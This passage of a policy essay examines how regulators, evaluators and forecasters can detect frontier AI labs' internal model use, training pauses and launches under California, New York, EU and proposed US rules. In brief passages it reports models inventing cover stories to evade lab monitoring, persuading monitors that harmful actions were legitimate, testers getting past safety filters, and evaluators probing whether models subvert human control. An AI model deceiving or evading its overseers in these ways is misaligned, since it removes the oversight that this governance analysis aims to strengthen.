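Labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception counts if a model uses it to evade the lab's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The employees who told Axios in November that internal models sometimes invent cover stories may have been describing such incidents. The lab is the first to judge how much the risk has risen, and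 outsiders would rarely find out if it judged wrongly.

The duty to report on internal use applies only to companies that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A lab with no sales and no high-revenue affiliate would be exempt, however capable its model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together earned every 17 minutes at the end of 2025.

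In January 2026 Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in frontier AI laws, all of which affect California's law. The California law's scope is unclear because it refers to labs using a model "extensively internally" without defining "extensively". It relies on periodic reports, although staff can modify an internal model at any time. It also doesn't provide for independent checks of what labs report. Kwon and Casper call this last problem circular, since regulators need information to start the oversight that could compel labs to provide it.

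New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March aligned it with California's law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shares much of the California law's wording, but several differences favour the regulator. A lab can depart from quarterly reporting only if the state agrees. It must report an incident within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

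The regulator, an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, can also pass labs' summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. California's law authorises officials to share incident and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention sharing the summaries. Sharing them could matter in an emergency, because a federal security agency can do more about a dangerous model than a state office.

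New York will also keep a register of large labs, with three named contacts at each to receive official questions, so an official who suspects a pause will know whom to call. But the register doesn't list models, and a lab could answer a question about a model as vaguely as it writes its summaries, unless the department uses its broad rulemaking power to require more detail.

### The European Union

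Labs can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Measure 7.1 of the code, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires a lab's report on a model to describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This is more specific than anything in the two state laws. But according to Kwon and Casper, the full report is due when the lab puts the model on the market. Staff may have used the model for months by then, and a lab that never puts it on the market may never have to write the report. In that case, regulators would have to rely mainly on the lab's general safety framework and on reports of serious incidents, which labs must file at any stage.

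Kwon and Casper read the act as covering some internal deployment, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. A lab might claim this exemption for a model that only its researchers use, but the claim would be weak if other staff used the model to write code for products.

Article 52 of the act applies at an earlier stage, requiring a lab to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation. Labs reserve computing power before a large run starts, so the Commission could receive the notice months before a launch. The notice would show that a lab was training a large model, but not what the lab would do with it. A lab might also argue that the duty doesn't apply until it intends to sell the model in Europe. Still,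 the Commission can demand documents from labs that the act covers and fine them for misleading answers, so officials could use an early notice to decide where to direct their questions.

### What a more useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose specific questions about internally deployed models. The table pairs some of these questions with what a forecaster might infer from the answers.

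| Proposed question | What a forecaster could infer |
|---|---|
| What share of the lab's internal AI use goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the past month? | How much staff depend on models that outsiders may not know about |
| How do their abilities differ from those of public models? | Whether a restricted release is likely, for example after a leap in hacking skill |
| Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they? | Whether a small test has become wide internal use |
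| Do the models work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | How much of the lab's research AI could be doing |
| What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | How easily a fault could pass into the next model |

Labs can reasonably object that their answers could reveal trade secrets, such as the existence of a new pre-training run long before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs give sensitive details to regulators or auditors first and publish them after a short delay. This would keep the details from competitors, provided the regulator or auditor could keep them secret. But a government office with files on every lab's unreleased models would attract spies, and a state agency may be easier to break into than the labs.

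A second objection is that disclosure could speed up the race it is meant to monitor. If one lab reported that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. The proposed answer is to give such figures only to regulators, or to publish them in a form that hides the totals. That is sensible, but it leaves journalists and campaign groups with little information.

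Charnock and colleagues would require scores on a few public tests after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Testing each internal model takes effort, but they reply that labs already publish such scores at launch, and that Anthropic voluntarily revealed that its staff reported becoming about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. They concede that confidentiality can't fully protect a lab whose practices would worry a regulator. From the public's point of view, revealing such practices to a regulator is a reason to require the report.

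### Whether a listed lab must tell investors

Anthropic has had duties to investors under American securities law since its listing in November, but it doesn't have to announce everything they would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors. A company breaks that rule when an omission makes something it has said misleading.

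Companies must report some events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days. These include a chief executive's departure and a material cybersecurity incident, but not a pause in research or training. A company would normally disclose a pause only in a regular financial report, and only if the pause was material, meaning a reasonable investor would very probably consider it important.

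A two-week halt to part of a lab's RL would rarely be material, but a delay to pre-training might be, especially if it meant missing the year's main product launch. Lawyers often argue that news was material by pointing to price movements, such as the rise in Anthropic's shares on the day it announced its delay.

The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. A lab that had already decided to postpone its next model would therefore take a serious risk if its prospectus implied that training was on schedule. It is unclear whether Anthropic faced this situation, because the company hasn't said when it decided to delay.

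A lab can avoid revealing much by warning only in general terms that safety work may delay its products. Courts have limited this tactic by ruling that a company can mislead investors if it calls a risk hypothetical after the risk has materialized. But the lab still doesn't have to say which part of training stopped or why.

Securities law also covers the labs unevenly. Google and Meta earn so much from advertising that a pause in one training run would seldom be material to their investors, even if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic's. Securities law probably helps forecasters mainly indirectly, because lawyers at a listed lab will check its public statements about training more carefully. A specific denial of a pause should therefore be somewhat more credible than before the listing.

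### Early access for government testers

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the US government test major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does this testing. Charnock and colleagues note that the companies have also given CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, which the companies then strengthened. Neither body is known to have published how much advance notice of a launch its access provided, so forecasters have to judge the usefulness of these agreements from their terms.

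*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, a lab can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and help choose those partners.

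Each step gives officials information that the public lacks. When a lab asks whether a model is covered, they learn that the model exists. Getting access to it suggests that a release to partners may be about a month away, and talks about who the partners should be are strong evidence of what form that release will take. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview and Anthropic had allowed the full 30 days, the government would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff did and possibly before Anthropic had decided to keep it from the public.

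But participating labs can allow much less than 30 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials at a White House meeting in August encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what the public will get, but it leaves less time to respond. A lab that never plans to share a model has no reason to submit it. Even after submitting a model, a lab can cancel the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

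Axios adds that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review and requires detailed logs of who uses it. If the limit covers the lab's employees as well as the government's, the framework also briefly restricts internal deployment, and the logs would help an investigator determine when staff started using the model. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

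Outsiders can't settle these questions, because the White House has kept the framework secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the capability threshold is classified and that companies wanted early clarity about models they were still developing. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered or which partners would get early access. The secrecy hurts smaller labs, which may have to plan products around rules they can't read. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

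The order rules out using the framework to create a licensing requirement. But Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a lab that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. That same month, the government used powers it already had to restrict two models. After Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department placed both under export controls and the company shut off access for everyone, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* recounts. Axios suggests that labs may now be wary of showing their most capable models. If so, heavy-handed use of these powers would push more models into internal deployment, where governments have the most trouble seeing them.

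In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a separate White House accord on safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted in December. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, then aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a lab could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract before any audit begins.

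### Three bills in Congress

Three major bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. As Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described it in July, the original version combined independent audits and incident reporting with national rules meant to prevent a patchwork of state laws. The revised bill relies on independent organisations to assess models and sets no binding federal safety standards. What the government learned about a model, and when, would depend on when those organisations got access to it and what they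 were required to report.

The MONITOR Act would require a lab to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the government would learn about every planned release from the lab's application. It would get little warning of other decisions, however. A lab that didn't want to reveal a model could keep it internal, and one that had paused training would apply later. An application would also be weaker evidence of a launch if labs applied early for models they might never release.

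The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Kwon and Casper cite a precedent in nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. An evaluator in the building could notice an idle training run or a sudden rise in staff access without waiting for a report. A lab could still hold sensitive discussions elsewhere, but would find it much harder to hide a model that hundreds of employees used every day.

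The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a lab's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its AI research. To enforce either rule, the government would need continuous information about the lab's internal work, which would probably be more useful to a forecaster than the test results.

Timing is the draft's main weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. Unless the evaluators were among the exceptions, the secretary could have the power to stop a dangerous model for a year and a half before anyone was inside the labs to report that it existed.

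All three bills need a capable agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a similar proposal for checks before release would have force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs. Having so few labs also makes resident evaluators affordable, since ten at each would total about 50 people.

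An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let regulators demand code, training data and model weights. But Kwon and Casper find that it could be enforced only once a company released a system externally, so it would miss models used only inside the company.

None of these measures focuses on a lab's plans. But in September 2024, under an order from President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report each quarter any very large training run they planned for the next six months. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final. The rule could have given officials up to half a year's notice of a training run, though a cautious lab might have listed every run it was considering, leaving officials unsure which ones would happen.

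### Intelligence agencies

Governments could also try to learn about labs' decisions by spying, but American law makes this difficult at home. A company incorporated in the United States counts as a "US person", so to intercept its communications for intelligence purposes, the government generally has to show a special court probable cause that the company is acting for a foreign power. Agencies may read what a lab publishes and accept what it volunteers, but they may not ask an allied service to do what their own rules forbid. The FBI can seek a warrant if it suspects a crime, but pausing a training run or keeping a model internal is not a crime.

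Foreign labs have much less protection from American surveillance than domestic ones. An American agency doesn't need a warrant to intercept messages between two executives in Beijing about their company's next launch. It would need a court order to read the same conversation between two OpenAI executives in San Francisco, and it almost certainly couldn't get one. American agencies might occasionally learn of a domestic lab's plans by intercepting messages from foreign spies who had stolen them, but privacy rules would limit how they could use or share information about an American company.

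Intelligence agencies have more legal freedom to collect information abroad than at home, but foreign AI progress has still surprised them. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, not years. Officials told Axios that the warning was urgent partly because Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to American ones faster than intelligence agencies had expected.

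This is only modest evidence that spying on labs works badly. The officials were anonymous, and the agencies may have had good information about some labs and missed others. The Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, switches between publicly available models, so there may have been no secret training run to discover. The warning also concerned what AI would soon be able to do, not what any lab's leaders would decide. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese labs might well have very good private models.

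Loosening the limits on domestic surveillance would be a bad way to get better forecasts. Surveillance of a lab would also collect its employees' conversations with journalists, lawyers and members of Congress. The government buys AI from these companies, regulates them and sometimes quarrels with them, so officials would have many temptations to misuse the information. That risk is hard to justify when they can question a domestic lab directly.

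### Comparing the powers

The table compares the options by how early they would alert a government, whether they cover internal use, how a lab could evade them, and how much they would restrict liberty and commerce. The ratings are judgements, and those for the bills depend on details that Congress could change.

| Power | Lead time | Internal use | Easiest way to reveal little | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
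| California's SB 53 | None; summaries often months late | Summarised | Choose a longer schedule and write vaguely | Low |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None; summaries often months late | Summarised | Write vaguely | Low |
| EU act and code | Perhaps months for a training run; little for a release | Described once the model is on sale | Never sell the model | Low to moderate |
| Securities law | Usually none | Only if material to investors | Judge the decision immaterial | Low |
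| Voluntary US testing | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Mostly missed | Submit the model late, or not at all | Moderate, because the rules are secret |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Depends on when assessors see the model | Uncertain | Give assessors little to pass on | Moderate |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | As long as approval takes | Mostly missed | Keep the model internal | High |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Possibly from before internal use | Covered | Keep discussions away from evaluators | High |
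| Spying on domestic labs | Potentially the longest | Covered | Decide in person | Very high, and mostly illegal |

The SAFE AI Act would reveal the most about labs' internal use of their models, but much of its downside comes from the power to block models and limit their growth. A government that only wanted to know what labs were doing could require the same access without taking on those powers. Labs would still have to share secrets with officials, but they wouldn't need permission to launch a product.

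A less burdensome measure would be to require a lab to file a short confidential notice within 72 hours of any of three events: it gives staff wide access to a model more capable than any it sells, a safety pause in training reaches one week, or it restarts that training. The government would have received a notice about Mythos Preview by 27 February, 39 days before the public announcement. The restart notice may be the most valuable, because restarting means that executives have judged the danger acceptable. The decisions disclosed in 2026 suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have filed only a handful of notices that year.

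The notice shouldn't automatically trigger penalties or an investigation. Anthropic has said that its old safety policy discouraged candour about thresholds. A punitive rule about pauses would likewise give labs a reason to keep training or to describe a pause as maintenance. Even under a lenient rule, some labs would be tempted to stop for six days instead of seven to avoid giving notice. Officials could rely on the notices only if someone with access to the lab's records checked them.

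## Embedded evaluators and public monitoring by civil society

Confidential notices from labs would be of little use unless someone could check them against the labs' records. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given a few outsiders access to some of those records, although no law requires it. An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who has employee-like access to a lab under an agreement with it. Evaluators study safety rather than business plans, but anyone who watches a model in training may learn what executives plan to do with it.

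### What the two labs agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like access") (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms in detail. The six have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can't see customer data or legally privileged documents, and they need special approval to see the models' architecture. Anthropic says it restricts access to the architecture because METR also works with other labs, and because architectural details would be harmful if they leaked but seldom matter for judging risk.

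METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove material in agreed categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs in one. METR keeps the right to tell the public how much access it got.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. METR plans to search OpenAI's largest RL run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed. Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which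 studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

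OpenAI and Anthropic could both stop cooperating with outside evaluators. The Apollo and Transluce pilots expire unless OpenAI extends them, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic already declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

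### Whether evaluators would know in time, and could say so

Embedded evaluators are more likely to learn of internal use than of any other decision. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. METR's team has about the same access as the staff who assess risk, so it should usually hear of such a review while it is happening. At OpenAI, Apollo can examine selected unreleased models, and Transluce will have access to at least one model that exists only inside the company.

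Embedded evaluators would have trouble warning the public. Transluce has agreed not to publish results about internal-only models. Its full findings go to the OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a launch, but not to the public. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which would give forecasters a vague clue.

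An earlier exercise shows how long the public might wait for evaluators' findings. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, so METR may have been using the model weeks before the public heard of it. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. METR also limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. Labs would be unlikely to give evaluators access without such confidentiality.

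The exercise did suit monitoring in one respect, because METR designed it to be repeated at intervals and did not tie it to launches. A lab therefore can't avoid review by never releasing a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of finished models could not have caught it.

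A team that samples a training run would probably notice within days that the run had stopped, but it would be less likely to foresee the stop. Sampling also can't reveal a delay to a run that hasn't started. METR's team had been at Anthropic for at least 46 days when Dario Amodei announced the delay to pre-training on 30 November, and it had not warned the public. The team may not have known about the delay, or it may have known and kept quiet, as its agreement probably required.

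Launch dates are even less related to what evaluators study. An evaluator at a listed company who accidentally revealed one could also face an insider-trading investigation if somebody traded on it.

### What access added in METR's reviews

On 20 October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. The reviewers had read the internal version of the report but did not have the new employee-like access. Their older terms let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic cut nothing from the review.

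They agreed that, as of 15 July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. As 春夏冬 explains, Anthropic had used a test of covert abilities as a proxy for a model's ability to evade its monitoring. The test left out tricks such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models later used in real incidents.

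The public version left out past examples of worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitoring had responded to them. After reading these in the internal version, the reviewers rated the monitoring as weaker, and two routes to sabotaged safety research as riskier, than they would have from public information alone. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

This would have helped a forecaster somewhat. If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, executives will face a harder decision about the next one. But the review came out 97 days after the date it assessed, in a year when OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models every few months.

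METR had much fuller access for its second review, which covered the section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, it again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public version would therefore have been more confident than Anthropic's staff that the speed-up was less than twofold.

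METR released its own estimate of the speed-up the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders had to take METR's better-informed opinion largely on trust.

Observers disagree about how much trust METR deserves. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an auditor with such ties would have to step aside. But in May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report quite sharply. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had emerged since. In all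 three reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. Those judgements of low risk may well have been correct, but nobody has yet seen what happens when METR thinks the risk is high.

Other evaluators differ in their financial ties to the labs. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, one of its evaluators. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

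Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature because labs don't make claims about risk that are structured enough to check. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe, but it matters much less for monitoring decisions. An evaluator doesn't need a settled science of risk to confirm from a lab's records whether a training run stopped on a given day.

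### What happened with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. On-site examiners can still miss warning signs in the reports they receive. In early 2012, traders at JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office built up positions that later lost the bank about $6.2 billion. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found in 2013 that the examiners did not follow up when the bank's routine reports showed the investment office repeatedly breaching its risk limits, then adopting a new model that roughly halved its measured risk.

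METR has only six people at Anthropic, so it is even more likely to overlook something. A written list of events that evaluators must always ask about, such as a changed threshold or a gap in the monitoring records, would help because nobody would have to recognise at the time that an event was important. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has similarly argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

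Supervisors saw many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but did not do enough to make the bank fix them, as the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors did not know about the findings because American law keeps them confidential.

Unlike those supervisors, METR can publish its criticism. But it cannot make Anthropic respond, whereas a bank examiner works for an agency that can issue fines and orders. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators in labs by law. A regulator could back these evaluators, but their findings might then become as secret as a bank examiner's.

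### An indicator list and a log

Groups without access to labs can still monitor them systematically. One useful tool is a public list of indicators, with a threshold and a response for each. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a group should adjust them after counting a year of false alarms.

| Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's AI agent attacks an outside system | The lab or the victim confirms it | Ask the lab within two days whether any training has stopped |
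| A lab announces a result beyond public models | Three public models fail at the same task with similar help | Log a probable internal model and ask when staff first used it |
| A lab finds a dangerous ability | It rates a model at or near its highest risk level | Raise the forecast of a restricted release |
| A new model's name appears in server messages | Two people find it independently | Alert organisations that need to prepare for a launch |
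| A lab loosens a safety threshold | It does so within 90 days of reporting that a model is close to it | Publish both versions and ask which model prompted the change |

The group should publish the lab's replies, including refusals. If a lab that usually answers within a day declines to answer one question, the refusal is weak evidence that the question touched on something the lab wants to keep secret.

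The second tool is a log of every known decision. Each entry needs the earliest and latest dates the lab could have made the decision, the date the public learned of it, and the source. It should also state which training stage or group of users the decision affected. For example, Anthropic's Model 2 existed inside the company by 15 July, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported its disclosure on 14 August. The disclosure lag was therefore at least 30 days.

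The log will always undercount recent decisions, because labs disclose some of them long after making them. Its maintainers should therefore keep a record of what it contained on each date. After a few years, a forecaster could use those records to estimate how many decisions from the last six months are still missing.

### Two forecast questions

A forecast question needs rules exact enough for a stranger to settle it. "Will Anthropic use a secret model internally in 2027?" fails badly. If "secret" just means unreleased, the answer is almost certainly yes, because staff use nearly every new model before launch. If it means that the public never hears of the model, nobody outside could settle the question. A better version asks how long the model stays inside:

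*Will Anthropic begin wide internal use of a new model between 1 January and 30 June 2027, then keep it from outside users for at least 60 days?*

- Wide internal use begins on the first day that at least 100 employees, excluding safety testers, can use the model for ordinary work.
- The model counts if Anthropic describes it as more capable overall than anything it has on general sale that day.
- Outside users include partners in a restricted release, but not evaluators or government testers.
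- Releasing a version with extra safeguards ends the wait, whatever its name, if Anthropic confirms that it comes from the same pre-training run.
- Judges accept written statements from Anthropic, a government body or an embedded evaluator, published by 31 December 2027.
- The possible outcomes are "yes", "no" and "not disclosed". Judges choose "not disclosed" if the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

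The answer for Mythos Preview would have been "no", because partners had it within 42 days. For Model 2, judges would need to know how many employees could use it, and an embedded evaluator could supply that kind of detail.

The third outcome keeps a lab's secrecy from counting as a "no". Cancelling the question when no information emerges would be worse, because only forecasts about labs that disclose information would be scored.

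The second question concerns a pause:

*Will OpenAI stop an RL run for safety reasons for at least seven days in a row, starting between 1 January and 31 March 2027?*

- The run must be training a model that OpenAI expects to be more capable than any it has on general sale.
- A stop means that RL is no longer changing the model. Tests and the training of other models may continue.
- OpenAI must give safety or security as a reason, though not necessarily the only one.
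- The date when training stopped decides the question. Judges accept evidence published by 30 September 2027.
- If OpenAI gives a vague length, judges use the shortest ordinary meaning, so "several weeks" counts as three.
- The outcomes are the same as for the first question.

The table applies these rules, and a vague alternative, to four decisions from 2026.

| Decision | "Will the lab pause training?" | Exact question |
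|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops RL on its newest models for two weeks, August | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments, August | Disputed: only some training stopped | No, if RL on the same models continued elsewhere |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, September | Yes | Not disclosed, unless OpenAI publishes the stage and length |
| Anthropic postpones pre-training, November | Disputed: training had not begun | No |

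The exact question doesn't cover the November delay, which may have mattered more than the two-week pause. A separate question would be a better way to forecast such delays, because loosening this one would bring back the disputes.

Forecasters can start from how often OpenAI and Anthropic began pauses or delays in 2026, which was in about 18 percent of their months. If half of those months contained a pause that met the question's rules, the monthly rate would be 9 percent, and the chance of at least one such pause in three months would be about 25 percent. The chance of a "yes" would be lower because OpenAI might not disclose the pause.

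### Harms of watching in public

A published forecast can change the decision it predicts. If a well-known site gives OpenAI an 80 percent chance of launching a model in May, Anthropic may rush its own model out in April, with less time for testing. A forecast that a pause is likely might make the pause easier to announce, or it might lead executives to publicly deny planning one and then feel bound by the denial. In either case, the forecaster's score would partly reflect the forecast's own influence. A group can reduce this problem by sealing its most sensitive forecasts. It publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, and reveals the text after the decision. Anyone can then check that the forecast hasn't changed, but nobody gets a warning before the decision unless the group also shares the forecast privately with a regulator.

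Monitoring also gives labs reasons to hide evidence. A lab that reads a public list of indicators will learn which traces to remove, as India did from American protests about its nuclear test site. Labs would probably remove server messages and staff talks first, because these are easy to control. Monitoring groups should therefore rely most on signs that are hard to hide, such as incidents that affect outsiders.

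A log can also penalise labs for being candid. Anthropic has disclosed more interventions in its training than Google or Meta, so a simple count would make it look like the most troubled lab. It would be fairer to rank labs by how long they take to disclose, with a visible blank for any lab that has disclosed nothing. Even so, labs have a reason to run fewer tests if they expect every bad result to become a headline.

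Anthropic said it cut evidence from METR's November assessment because of competitors. When a committee of British MPs asked for the full text, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused because the material could help other developers, but conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the better argument, since a good reason not to publish something may not justify keeping it from a committee, although every additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely.

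Competitors learn very little from a log compiled from announcements and news stories, because they read the same sources. A leak about an ongoing pause would be more useful to them, because they would know they had a few weeks to catch up. A group that receives such a leak should tell a regulator immediately. The group can wait until training restarts to tell everyone else, unless the lab is putting people in danger.
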